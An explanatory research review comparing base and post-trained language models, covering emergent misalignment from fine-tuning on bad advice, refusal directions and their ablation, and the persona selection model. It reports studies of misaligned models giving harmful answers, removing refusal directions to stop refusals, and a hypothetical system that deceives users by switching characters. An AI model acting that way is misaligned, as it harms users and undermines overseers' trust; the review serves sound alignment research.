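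S = q(misaligned answer) − q(aligned answer).

Subtracting the original model's S from the fine-tuned model's S gives a double difference, which cancels any equal shift in the log probability of every token. Suppose fine-tuning adds 0.5 to each token. The misaligned answer's average might go from −2.0 to −1.5 and the aligned answer's from −1.2 to −0.7. The misaligned answer is now more probable, but S stays at −0.8. With totals instead of averages, the same shift would add 100 to a 200-token answer and only 50 to a 100-token answer, so it wouldn't cancel.

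Haseeb and Tahir fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. They call the original model "Base", but it is an instruct model, so they don't compare their results with a pretrained model. They also sampled 16 answers to each of nine prompts, and another model judged whether each answer was misaligned and whether it was coherent.

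| | Medical | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in S, 50 pairs used to develop the method | 0.448 | 0.470 | 0.412 |
| Change in S, 10 other pairs | 0.290 | 0.296 | 0.290 |
| S after fine-tuning, nine test pairs | −0.009 | 0.013 | −0.022 |
| Misaligned answers to the nine test prompts | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| After replacing five selected attention heads | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| After replacing random attention heads | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

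With natural logarithms, a change of 0.29 means that each token of the misaligned answer became about a third more probable, on average, relative to the aligned answer. The medical model wrote both answers in every pair, which might have favoured it, but the other two models showed similar changes.

Haseeb and Tahir also sampled answers because S doesn't estimate how often a model behaves badly. On the nine test pairs, S is close to zero, while the finance model gives misaligned answers about half the time and the sports model about 42% of the time. No formula connects these rates to S, so a value near zero doesn't show that a model is evenly balanced between good and bad answers. The average also hides large differences between prompts. For the medical model, S ranges from −0.33 to 0.62. Averaging a score over tokens has a further drawback because, as *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not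 Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out, it is unclear how to sample from a length-averaged likelihood.

### Harmless training also raises the score

Nadaf's results show why a control model is needed even with paired answers. One version of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct was trained on bad examples in four subject areas, and another on the same amount of equally varied harmless data. Both scored the same harmful and harmless answers to unrelated questions. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones.

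| Change after fine-tuning | Bad data | Harmless data |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability of harmful answers (nats) | +128 | +115 |
| Log probability of harmless answers (nats) | +84 | about +77 |
| Harmful minus harmless (nats) | about +44 | about +38 |

Judged on sampled answers, the models were very different: 26.9% were misaligned after training on bad data, against 1.0% after training on harmless data.

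Harmful answers became far more probable even in the model that almost never produced them, so a graph of their scores alone would make the two models look much alike. Pairing harmful answers with harmless ones removes most of the general shift but still leaves a rise of about 38 nats after harmless training. A third subtraction, of the harmlessly trained model's change, leaves only about 6 nats that are specific to bad data. Nadaf hasn't identified why fine-tuning raises the harmless answers' scores.

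Haseeb and Tahir trained a model on good medical advice, and none of the model's 112 sampled answers was misaligned. They report its paired score on ten pairs (−0.151), but not how much it changed from the original model's score.

### Shared attention heads

Haseeb and Tahir mainly wanted to find out whether the three misaligned models rely on the same components. They looked at attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. They calculated the average difference between a model's activations on misaligned and aligned answers. Then they copied the output of one head at a time from the misaligned model into the original, and measured how far this moved the original's activations in the direction of that difference.

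Three of the 368 heads were among the top five in all three models. Replacing each misaligned model's top five with the original model's versions cut the rate of misaligned answers, as the table shows, without making the answers less coherent. Replacing random heads from the same layers had much less effect. The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable between misaligned models. Giving one model another's versions restored, on average, 59% to 119% of the heads' original effect on S.

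This is good evidence that the selected heads contribute to the behaviour in these models. It is weaker evidence of a general mechanism, because all three models started from the same weights, each had only one training run, and the final test used nine prompts. It also doesn't help decide whether the misalignment is a new tendency or a return to base behaviour, because restoring the instruct model's heads should reduce it in either case.

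### How well the pretrained model predicts the misaligned one

Zhang and colleagues compared pretrained and misaligned models question by question. They had a judge score sampled answers from 0 (harmful) to 100 (harmless), rather than measuring the likelihood of a fixed text. If fine-tuning returned a model to its base behaviour, the two models should get similarly low scores on the same questions.

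The models' scores agreed only to a limited extent. On 1,414 everyday questions and 320 questions designed to test harmfulness, the average correlation between the models' scores was about 0.30, which corresponds to about 9% shared variance. The typical scores also differed significantly in three of five comparisons on the everyday questions and in all seven on the harmfulness questions.

Even this modest correlation may not come from a return to base behaviour, because almost any model may give harmful answers to some questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing the misaligned model with a pretrained model from another family. If the correlation were just as high there, the questions would be the likely cause. The pretrained models also received the questions in a different format, which could have lowered the original correlation.

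Zhang and colleagues made better predictions using the model's activations on each question before the harmful fine-tuning, which predicted 20% to 50% of the variance in scores afterwards. This worked with both the pretrained and the instruct model. The earlier model therefore affects which questions get bad answers, but so do the fine-tuning data, since different datasets produced different patterns.

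### Equal scores with different causes

Two models can give an answer the same probability for different reasons. In an invented example, a base model gives a 2% chance that the next speaker is a villain in a story, and a 10% chance that such a villain would express the harmful wish. A misaligned model gives a 20% chance that the speaker is a malicious assistant, and a 1% chance that this assistant would express it. Both models therefore give the wish a probability of 0.2%, a surprisal of about 9 bits. A researcher could tell the models apart by making clear in the prompt that the text isn't a story. The base model's probability should then fall sharply, while the misaligned model's might not.

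*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves that two models can have an arbitrarily small Kullback-Leibler divergence between their predictions and still represent their inputs very differently. The proof covers a class of models that includes GPT-style language models. It doesn't show that Giordani's models differ in this way, but similar scores on one answer are much weaker evidence of similar representations than the near-identical predictions in the theorem.

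### Supplied answers and sampled answers

A high score for a supplied answer doesn't mean that the model would write it, because the model predicts each word from the supplied text before it. After "I wish I could kill", the next words may be easy to predict even for a model that would almost never have written "kill". *Agree to Disagree?* (2025), which compares ways of testing whether models misgender people, raises the related problem that the supplied text after the word of interest may be unlike anything the model would write.

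*Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) found such a mismatch. Llama-3.2-3B gave human-written responses a clearly higher probability than Qwen2.5-3B did, but the two models' own responses resembled the human ones about equally.

The very low probabilities are another reason for caution. If Giordani's figures are in nats, a typical answer that helps with a harmful request has a probability of about 10⁻⁷² under the misaligned model and 10⁻¹⁰² under the instruct model, so neither would ever produce that exact text. How often a model gives harmful answers depends on the total probability of all the harmful answers it could write, and a few supplied answers may not represent them well.

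Sampling answers from the base and misaligned models would be a more direct test of whether the misaligned model has returned to base behaviour, but even equal rates of harmful answers wouldn't be enough to show that it has. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, in eight models fine-tuned on thirteen datasets. Models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment often differed greatly in which of these behaviours had increased.

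## Shortened answers tested against the base model

Scores are better evidence about a cause when the competing explanations predict different results. An experiment published in April 2026 used base models to distinguish between two such explanations. The researchers found that chat models give much shorter and less informative answers when told to avoid something trivial, such as commas. They wanted to know whether this happens because full answers without commas are too improbable for a model to write, or because of post-training.

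### The effect of banning commas

The experiment used 40 everyday questions, such as how vaccines work and how to prepare for a job interview. Each chat model answered them normally and then with an extra sentence in the prompt, such as "Do not use any commas in your response." Six versions of this sentence banned commas, colons, semicolons, lists, the word "the", or five linking words such as "however". Two more banned commas along with either colons or lists.

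GPT-4o then compared the normal and restricted answers side by side, in random order, and scored each from 1 to 10 for comprehensiveness. The average score fell by 17% for Mistral 7B, 26% for Llama 3.1 8B, 31% for GPT-4o-mini, 38% for Olmo 3 7B and Qwen3 30B, and 48% for Qwen2.5 7B. GPT-4o-mini's answers shrank from an average of 472 words to 216. The comma ban was among the most harmful restrictions and lowered Qwen2.5's score by 71%.

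Ten people with graduate-level education in science or engineering also compared answers from three of the models, without knowing which were restricted. The comprehensiveness scores they gave fell by almost the same amounts: 17% for Mistral, 27% for Llama and 47% for Qwen2.5. The loss is much harder to see when a judge reads one answer at a time. GPT-4o-mini's scores for Llama fell by only 3.5% that way, compared with 23.4% when the answers were judged side by side.

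The researchers also had GPT-4o list the facts in some of the normal answers and check which ones appeared in the restricted versions. Only about half did. This probably overstates the loss, because even a second normal answer to the same question would leave out some of the first one's facts. Under the list ban, for example, answers kept 89% of their length but only 58% of the facts. Comparing two normal answers would show how much of the loss is ordinary variation.

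### Answering first and rewriting afterwards

To find out whether the models could write full answers that obeyed a ban, the researchers had each model answer the question normally. The model then rewrote its answer to meet the constraint, with an explicit instruction to keep it comprehensive. The researchers tested this on three models, with the bans on commas and the word "the".

When the original prompt included the ban, Llama and Mistral wrote answers about half as long as normal. Their two-pass answers were 96% and 91% of normal length, respectively. Under the ban on "the", Qwen2.5's answers were 16% of normal length with the ban in the original prompt and 79% with two passes. Under the comma ban, they rose only from 9% to 40%. For a question about vaccines, its normal answer had 402 words, its restricted answer had 55, and its two-pass answer had 323.

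The models could therefore write much fuller answers than they gave at first. The researchers call the short answers a "planning failure", meaning that the model settles on a minimal answer when the prompt includes the ban. However, the rewriting prompt contained both a request for a comprehensive answer and the content itself. Adding the same request to the original prompt would show how much of the recovery came from the request alone.

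*The Format Tax* (2026) reports a similar pattern for requests to use a structured format. Average accuracy was 61.5% when models answered freely and 57.3% when the prompt asked for the format. Software that forced the output to follow the format lowered accuracy further, to 55.7%. Most of the loss therefore came from the request. Separating the task from the formatting reversed the loss.

### Two explanations and their predictions

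A model told to avoid commas or the word "the" might give a short answer because full answers that obey the ban are very improbable text, so it may have few good ways to continue. If so, even a base model should assign much lower probability to the full restricted answers than to normal ones. If the cause is instead how post-training taught the model to respond to such requests, the base model should assign them only slightly lower probability.

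The researchers could test this with the two-pass answers because they are full answers written under the ban. They computed the perplexity of each answer, given the question, under the base version of the model that wrote it, using 20 combinations of question and ban per model. The ratio in the table compares full restricted answers with normal ones.

| Base model | Normal answer | Short restricted answer | Full restricted answer | Ratio | Normal length recovered by rewriting |
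|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.8 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.15 | 96% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 1.51 | 91% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.0 | 5.6 | 5.1 | 2.54 | 59% |

For Llama, the full restricted answers are barely more surprising than normal ones, which is strong evidence against the first explanation. Mistral's ratio is higher but still modest. Even Qwen's 5.1 is low compared with the perplexity of 13 that Zhong and colleagues found for Reddit stories, although they used a different model and gave it no question.

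The perplexities of 1.8 and 2.0 are evidence about the cause of short answers because one explanation requires a large gap between them and the other doesn't. Each comparison uses a single model to score both texts, so a general difference between base and chat models can't produce the result. The main weakness is that the predictions were "dramatically elevated" and "modest", with no numerical threshold between them. A ratio of 1.15 is clearly modest, but 2.54 could fit either prediction.

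The researchers treat Qwen as a partial exception. Its ratio was 1.80 for the ban on "the" and 3.28 for the comma ban, which was also the ban it recovered from least. They conclude that planning is still the main problem, but that comma-free prose is also hard for Qwen to write. Models with higher ratios recovered less, but three models are too few to establish a trend, since this order would occur by chance one time in six.

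They also suggest that Qwen's post-training moved comma-free prose further from what the base model would write. But post-training can't have changed the base model's probabilities, so it could have affected the score only through the text, by giving the chat model an unusual way of rewriting without commas. Scoring comma-free answers written by people or by another model would help show how much of the effect comes from the difficulty of avoiding commas and how much from the way Qwen rewrites.

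### The effect of answer length

The researchers rely most on the comparison between Qwen's short and full restricted answers. If the chat model were drifting towards more probable text, its short answers should have lower perplexity than its full ones, but they have higher perplexity (5.6 against 5.1). Llama's short answers also have higher perplexity than its full ones, but Mistral's have lower perplexity (2.2 against 2.8).

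Length alone could explain Qwen's difference, because short texts tend to have higher perplexity than long ones. *LMD3* (2024), a study of how training data affects performance, restricted its comparisons to a range of lengths for this reason. Under the comma ban, Qwen's short answers were less than a quarter as long as its rewrites. A fairer test would compare each short answer with a passage of the same length from the start of the full answer.

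Length matters much less for the main ratio in Llama and Mistral, whose full restricted answers were nearly as long as their normal ones. Length may have raised Qwen's ratio, because Qwen's comma-free rewrites were only 40% of normal length.

Perplexity also doesn't show how probable a whole answer is. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of *War and Peace*, which is bound to have a much lower total probability than *The Little Prince* because it is much longer. If Qwen's two restricted answers about vaccines had the average perplexities in the table and one token per word, the total surprisal would be about 137 bits for the 55-word answer and about 759 bits for the 323-word answer. The short answer would be far more probable as a whole despite its higher perplexity.

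Neither figure shows why the chat model wrote the short answer. It generated each token from its own probabilities, with the ban in its prompt, and the base model's scores don't measure those probabilities. Scoring both answers with the chat model under the original restricted prompt would show where the short one became more probable.

Llama's ratio could also be low even if a few words were difficult. A ratio of 1.15 adds about 80 bits over a 400-token answer, and all of them could come from 16 places where avoiding "the" adds 5 bits each. Token-by-token scores would show whether they do.

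Each rewrite started from a normal answer that the base model already predicted well, and it probably kept much of that answer's structure and wording. The rewrite's low perplexity shows that at least one full, restricted answer is reasonably probable, but other good answers, written from scratch, might be much less probable.

### Whether base models also give worse answers

The researchers repeated the experiment with the base versions of the three models. The table shows the change in comprehensiveness and how often GPT-4o preferred the normal answer.

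| Model | Chat: change | Chat: normal preferred | Base: change | Base: normal preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −26% | 98% | −8% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −48% | nearly 100% | +7% | 45% |
| Mistral 7B | −17% | 78% | −11% | 59% |

The base models' average losses are smaller and less consistent, which supports the view that post-training creates most of the problem. But some of their individual losses are large. When "the" was banned, Llama's base model lost 23% and its chat model 24%, while Mistral's base model lost 24% and its chat model 20%. Llama's base model has a smaller average loss partly because its answers improved when the prompt banned lists.

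Base models may also do better because they ignore the ban. In *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, Schall and de Melo (2025) tested models on IFEval, a set of prompts with checkable instructions, some of which forbid certain punctuation. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B followed only 3.2% of the instructions, compared with 84.1% for the chat version. If a base model keeps using commas, its normal and restricted answers will be similar in quality, even if obeying the ban would have made the restricted answers worse. The comparison should therefore include only base answers that obey the ban.

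Another solution is to enforce the restriction while the model writes. *Decoding-Level Taboo* (Kamijo, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2026) describes doing this by blocking the most probable token whenever the model was about to start a new word, without mentioning the restriction in the prompt. The table shows the share of previously solved school mathematics problems that each model still solved.

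| Model | Base | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8% | 48% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 15% | 45% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 25% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 16% |

In three of the four families, the chat model handled the restriction much better than the base model, so post-training doesn't make models worse at finding alternative wording in general. The result is still compatible with a planning failure, because a model that hasn't been told about a restriction can't respond to it by planning a short answer. The mathematics answers actually became about 1.4 times as long. But this restriction blocks different words at each step, so the result doesn't show what the base models would do under an enforced comma ban.

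Schall and de Melo found mixed results when they required models to answer reading-comprehension questions in JSON, a structured data format. The base versions of Llama and Mistral became more accurate, while their chat versions became less accurate. In the other three model families that had both versions, the base model lost more accuracy than the chat model. For OLMo 7B, accuracy fell from 72.0% to 38.0% in the base model and from 59.4% to 50.6% in the chat model.

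### Signs of a decision before the answer starts

If the chat models plan a short answer as soon as they read the ban, their activations should reveal this before they write anything. The researchers took the activations at the last token of each prompt and fitted a linear model to predict the length of the coming answer. In five chat models, the best predictions explained between 51% and 94% of the variation in length. In the base versions of Llama and Qwen2.5, the predictions were always worse than guessing the average length.

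This is weaker evidence of planning than it seems. The prompts included questions with and without bans, and the bans made chat models' answers much shorter, so a predictor could do well just by detecting a ban. It would do best in the models whose answers shrank most, which matches the reported results, and it would fail in base models if the ban didn't affect their answer lengths. In Qwen2.5's chat model, activations from the earliest layer tested already explained 77% of the variation in answer length. Predicting length among prompts with the same ban would be a better test.

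The perplexity comparison also does not show what the chat models learned. They may depend on familiar templates that a ban disrupts, as the researchers propose, or they may treat an unusual restriction as a sign that the user wants a short, plain answer. Both explanations predict a modest ratio, because under both, full answers that obey the restriction can still be probable under the base model.

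Another experiment on opening phrases is ambiguous in the same way. The researchers told Qwen2.5 to skip greetings and phrases such as "Certainly!" and start with the first substantive sentence. Its answers shrank from 448 words to 113. They suggest that the usual opening leads the model to write a detailed answer, but the instruction may also have worked as a request to be brief. One could test this by leaving out the instruction and supplying the first few substantive words of the answer. If the model then wrote at its usual length, the missing opening couldn't be the cause of the shorter answers.

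## Refusal, and behaviour the base model already has

A behaviour can be very improbable under a base model and constant in its chat model even if post-training did not create it. In 2024, a direct test showed that base models already have some tendency to refuse harmful requests, although researchers had commonly assumed that refusal came entirely from fine-tuning.

### Base models that refuse

In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 1 7B) and to a chat version of each. Each request appeared as the user's turn in a dialogue, and the model wrote the assistant's turn. An answer counted as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the chat models 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of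 harmless requests, so the base models weren't refusing at random.

These figures are shares of requests, not probabilities. The models always wrote the most probable next token, which can exaggerate a difference. Suppose that refusing and complying are the only options, and that post-training raises the probability of refusing from 0.4 to 0.6 on every request. The measured refusal rate then goes from 0% to 100%, although the surprisal of a refusal falls by only 0.58 bits.

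Kissane and colleagues tested whether base and chat models refuse in the same way internally. They computed a "refusal direction" by subtracting a model's average activations on harmless requests from its average activations on harmful ones. Adding this direction to a base model's activations made it refuse more than 88% of harmful requests, whether the direction came from the base model or the chat model. Removing it from the base versions of Qwen and Gemma nearly stopped them refusing. In these two families, chat training seems to have strengthened a mechanism the base model already had.

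The results differed for Llama 1, whose developers collected its pretraining web text before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The base model still refused about half of the harmful requests, but bluntly, whereas Vicuna, a chat model built on it, gave long moral explanations. Removing the refusal direction barely changed how often the base model refused. In Vicuna, removal effectively reduced refusals only when the direction came from Vicuna itself rather than the base model. This suggests that fine-tuning taught Vicuna additional or different refusal mechanisms. Llama 1 is only one model, though, and a weak one that sometimes just repeated the request, so its age may not explain the difference.

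### Directions that transfer one way

Du, Li and colleagues (2025) later found more change than the Qwen and Gemma results suggest. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, they computed refusal directions for the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B, and for a model other researchers had made from the same base by supervised fine-tuning alone. The base model's direction was almost unrelated to the other two. The table gives the share of requests each model refused.

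| Requests and intervention | Base | Supervised fine-tuning only | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, no intervention | 21% | 99% | 98% |
| Harmful, model's own direction removed | 17% | 79% | 1% |
| Harmful, base model's direction removed | 17% | 99% | 95% |
| Harmless, no intervention | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmless, model's own direction added | 59% | 100% | 100% |
| Harmless, base model's direction added | 59% | 85% | 8% |

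The chat model's refusals hardly depend on the base model's refusal direction. Du and colleagues found that this direction mostly fails when moved into the chat model, including in the Qwen and Gemma models that Kissane and colleagues had used. The two studies are compatible because Kissane and colleagues moved the chat model's direction into the base model, where it does work.

Post-training may still have built the chat model's mechanism from something already in the base model. Removing the base model's own direction lowered its refusals only from 21% to 17%, so that direction may be a poor measurement of whatever makes the base model refuse. The model with only supervised fine-tuning also had a direction that worked well in Meta's chat model, where removing it cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 36% and adding it raised refusals of harmless ones to 98%. Different developers fine-tuned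 these two models, so their shared direction may reflect something in the base model that both kinds of training strengthened, though it may also reflect similar training data.

Other parts of the model changed much less. Du and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the base model's activations to tell true statements from false ones. In all six datasets, its accuracy on the chat model's activations was within 4 percentage points of that of a classifier trained on the chat model.

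### Base models that have read chatbots

Newer base models could have learned to refuse from ChatGPT refusals that people have posted across the web. Kissane and colleagues couldn't rule this out for Qwen and Gemma. Commenters on their post added that Qwen2's pretraining data included instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models, and that Google had filtered unsafe material out of Gemma 2's pretraining data. Qwen 1.5 may have been trained on similar data to Qwen2, but less is known about it.

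Chatbot text in the training data can't explain every refusal. Pythia 12B, whose training text predates ChatGPT, refused 13% of the harmful requests in a follow-up test. With a system prompt describing a helpful, polite AI assistant, it refused all of them, often claiming it couldn't do the task. Kissane and colleagues give no matching figure for harmless requests, so the model may not have been responding to harm. One commenter suggested that base models refuse because people expect an "assistant" in a text to have more scruples than, say, a "henchman".

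Some developers now put instruction data into pretraining on purpose. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) describes this as a common warm-up before supervised fine-tuning, and reports that making instruction data about 1% of the samples significantly reduces the instruction tuning a model needs later. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two continuations of one partly trained model, one on natural text alone and the other with 7% instruction data added. Either version could be called a base model, but the instruction data raised the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by about 7 points.

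As with "delve into", comparing a chat model with such a base model can hide part of the effect of assistant-style training. Scoring the same refusals with a pair of base models like Index's would show how much instruction data contributes before post-training begins.

When the training text is public, researchers can also search it for the behaviour. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced chatbots' standard denials of being conscious in Pythia and OLMo 2 models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. Pythia's pretraining text contains almost no assistant transcripts, while OLMo 2's does contain them. Yet these denials were almost absent from the pretraining text and very common in the much smaller set of fine-tuning examples. Supervised fine-tuning made the models describe themselves as AI by default, and preference training then suppressed claims of consciousness. Such counts are better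 evidence of a phrase's origin than its surprisal is.

When Šekrst left out the chat template, most of these trained self-descriptions disappeared and the models behaved much like base models again, so here too, using text without the template can hide the effect of post-training.

### Good answers with low probability

A base model may have learned which answer belongs to which request and still almost never give it. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, tested this by pairing the right answer to an instruction with a good answer to some other, randomly chosen instruction. A model passes if

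p(right answer | instruction) > p(other answer | instruction).

Llama 2 7B correctly matched answers to instructions in 80.4% of cases as a base model and in 77.4% after instruction tuning. Guessing would give 50%. For OLMo 7B, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. The base models did at least as well as the tuned ones, but they gave all the good answers such low probabilities that they rarely wrote one.

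Training could bring out the right answer without teaching the model which answer fits which question. Suppose, for example, that someone asks for a tiramisu recipe, and tuning lowers the surprisal of every assistant-style answer by 120 bits, whatever the question.

| Continuation | Base: surprisal (bits) | Tuned: surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| A tiramisu recipe | 150 | 30 |
| Advice on writing a CV | 190 | 70 |
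| A request for a cake recipe | 40 | 40 |

The base model is far more likely to continue with another request than with the recipe. After tuning, the recipe is the most probable of the three continuations. Its surprisal fell by 120 bits, but the gap between the recipe and the less probable CV advice stayed at 40 bits. The drop measures how much more probable answers in general became. The recipe's original surprisal of 150 bits is therefore not evidence that the base model had no link between the request and the recipe.

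Hewitt and colleagues came close to running this experiment. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 1,030 answers without the instructions they responded to. An AI judge preferred this model's answers to those of a normally tuned model 43.3% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality. The rate for the base model was 2.4%. A model fine-tuned only on poems written from titles reached 23.7%, and it could still write ordinary answers to other requests. Applying three hand-written rules to the base model's probabilities, without any fine-tuning, gave 24.4%. The rules made stopping gradually more likely, penalised repetition, and adjusted the probabilities of 15 words.

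Llama 2's pretraining data might have included instruction data. OLMo 7B's developers hadn't intentionally included any, but training that model on answers alone still raised its score from 4.7% to 43.7%.

*Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) reports that models trained on answers alone rejected unsafe requests at rates approaching those of models trained on paired requests and answers. Since this training never showed the models which requests went with which answers, their ability to identify unsafe requests must have come largely from pretraining.

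The ranking test is an easy one, however. A tiramisu recipe shares words and a topic with the request, and CV advice doesn't, so a model can pass without preferring a good recipe to a bad one. The test also compares total probabilities, which favour short answers. For refusal, a more demanding version would score the same refusal and the same compliant opening after matched harmful and harmless requests:

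[surprisal(comply) − surprisal(refuse)] after a harmful request − [surprisal(comply) − surprisal(refuse)] after a harmless one.

A positive result under the base model would mean that it is more likely to refuse harmful requests than harmless ones, even if it rarely refuses either. Comparing this with the chat model's result would show whether post-training increased the difference or only made refusals more common for both kinds of request.

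### Creating a behaviour or making it more likely

Saying that a base model already "has" a behaviour is uninformative if it only means that the model gives the behaviour some probability above zero. A language model gives every token a probability above zero, so any text that anyone could write has a finite surprisal under the base model, including proofs that no one has found. In this sense post-training never creates anything. The reward formula, for example, only multiplies probabilities that the starting model already assigned.

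What it takes to bring out a behaviour helps show how much post-training had to supply. If a short prompt or unrelated fine-tuning is enough, most of what the behaviour requires was already in the base model. If the behaviour appears only after training on many examples of it, more of it probably came from those examples. By this standard, base models already had a rough tendency to refuse harmful requests. Chat training made refusal far more consistent and, at least in Llama 1 and Llama 3.1, probably changed how it works internally. Much more of OLMo 2's tendency to deny being conscious came from its fine-tuning data.

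### The persona selection model

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, apply an idea similar to the persona explanation of emergent misalignment to chatbots' behaviour in general. They work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and say that others had the idea before them. In their account, a model learns many characters, or personas, in pretraining, because predicting text requires predicting what people and fictional characters will do. Post-training then "elicits and refines" one of them, the Assistant. On this view, a chatbot's answers are like a character's lines in a story, and the Assistant's traits largely explain the chatbot's behaviour.

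Under the persona selection model, each training example is evidence about what kind of character would give that answer. Only unrequested flaws suggest a malicious or careless character, which would explain why training on insecure code causes broad misalignment only when the user didn't ask for insecure code.

In another experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but gave it no example answers. When they later told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, so the description had changed its behaviour as examples would.

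Marks and colleagues also point to behaviour that post-training had no obvious reason to reward. Claude Sonnet 4.5, explaining why humans crave sugar, wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies". When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, the model gave the goal as making paperclips, which is familiar from stories about dangerous AI. Pretraining text is the likely source of both behaviours.

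### The Assistant Axis

The most direct internal evidence comes from Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*. They had three chat models play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost, and recorded the average activations for each. They defined the Assistant Axis as the model's average activations during its default behaviour minus the average for the characters. This axis nearly matched the direction along which the characters differed most. Evaluators and consultants were near the Assistant's end, and ghosts and bards were at the other.

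To test whether the axis exists before post-training, Lu and colleagues took it from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the activations of the base versions. The base models then completed openings such as "My job is to". With stronger steering towards the Assistant, more completions were in the voice of therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and fewer were about a religious purpose. Lu and colleagues conclude that the Assistant derives mainly from helpful human characters, and that associations such as being an AI came later.

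This shows that the direction already has a related meaning in the base models, but not that they use it without intervention. The refusal results are a reason for caution, because there too a chat model's direction worked in the base model, while the base model's direction mostly failed in the chat model. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) provides the missing test of base-to-chat transfer for some character traits. Directions taken from early in pretraining still changed how strongly the finished chat model showed those traits, so transfer works both ways for at least these traits.

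### How far selection can explain a chat model

Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. They discuss a strict version in which fine-tuning only changes how probable each character is, and consider it too strong. Surprisal shows why. If the base model's probability for a text is a weighted sum over characters k,

p_base(text) = Σ p(k) p(text | k),

then it can't be smaller than any single term in the sum. So selecting one character can lower the surprisal of a text by at most log 1/p(k). If the Assistant had a probability of one in a thousand before post-training, no text could lose more than 10 bits in total, however long it was.

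Actual drops are far larger. Nik Khah and Bahreini's figure for OLMo 2 stories written after DPO, 0.567 nats per token, comes to about 245 bits over a 300-token story. Selection alone would require a character with a prior probability of about 1 in 2²⁴⁵, and it makes little sense to say that the base model already had a character that improbable. Part of the drop comes from the general narrowing of predictions, which isn't selection either. This argument doesn't affect the looser version, in which post-training also refines the character, but that version is harder to test.

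One of Anthropic's experiments compares base and chat probabilities directly. The text is a user's message that promises one task if a coin lands heads and another if it lands tails, and it stops just before the result. One task is among those Claude Sonnet 4.5 most often chooses, and the other is harmful. In one example, the chat model gave 88% probability to the result that led to the preferred task and 1% to the other. The pattern held across 50 versions, including ones with heads and tails swapped. The base model usually gave each result about 50%.

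Post-training clearly changed these predictions in the user's turn, where the Assistant isn't speaking. The model itself may have acquired preferences, separate from those of any character. Alternatively, the Assistant's traits may have carried over into other text, or the model may have learned to predict outcomes the Assistant would prefer. The coin-flip results don't show which explanation is right.

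Stronger evidence suggests that post-training can add something new. Reinforcement learning has produced superhuman play at chess and Go in networks that started from random weights and never saw a human game. These networks had no characters to select from, so training alone can produce skilled, goal-directed behaviour. Marks and colleagues also cite evidence that small pretrained models gained new abilities from fine-tuning on hard chess puzzles. Other researchers found that models struggled to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pretraining text, which supports the opposite view.

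Researchers comparing the internal features of base and post-trained models have found some that exist only in the post-trained models, including features for refusal and for questions about the model's emotions. In one study, these features made up less than 1% of the total. But Marks and colleagues warn that current methods may be better at finding features inherited from pretraining than new ones. They also expect that much more post-training would allow more new goals and abilities to develop.

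A new goal could even arise from familiar characters. In an example by Marks and colleagues, a base model can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train the model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to answer as Alice but switch to Bob when the Olympics come up. Neither character lies, but the system as a whole deceives its users. The base model's surprisal might not reveal the deception, because each answer is ordinary for one of the characters and post-training adds only the rule for switching between them.

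### Measuring fine-tuning's part in one answer

Scores compare the outputs of two models, but researchers can also measure what fine-tuning contributes inside the chat model as it processes a prompt. *TuCo* (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2025) introduced a measure of this called Tuning Contribution. It relies on each layer of a language model adding its output to a list of running totals, from which the model computes its next-token probabilities after the last layer.

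The researcher runs the chat model on a prompt and saves the running list before every layer. Each saved list then goes into the matching layer of the base model. The base layer's output is the pretraining part, and the chat layer's output minus the base layer's is the fine-tuning part. The two add up exactly to what the chat model computed. If P and F are the totals of these parts over all layers, at the last token of the prompt, then

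TuCo = |F| / (|P| + |F|),

where the bars mean the sum of the absolute values. The result lies between 0 and 1, and costs about as much to compute as running two models.

TuCo can detect a contribution that doesn't appear in the output. In an invented example, a base model and its chat-tuned version each have two layers and a single running number that starts at 0. The second layer is the same in both models and always adds whatever brings the number to 4.

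| | Base model adds | Chat model adds | Pretraining part | Fine-tuning part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Layer 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

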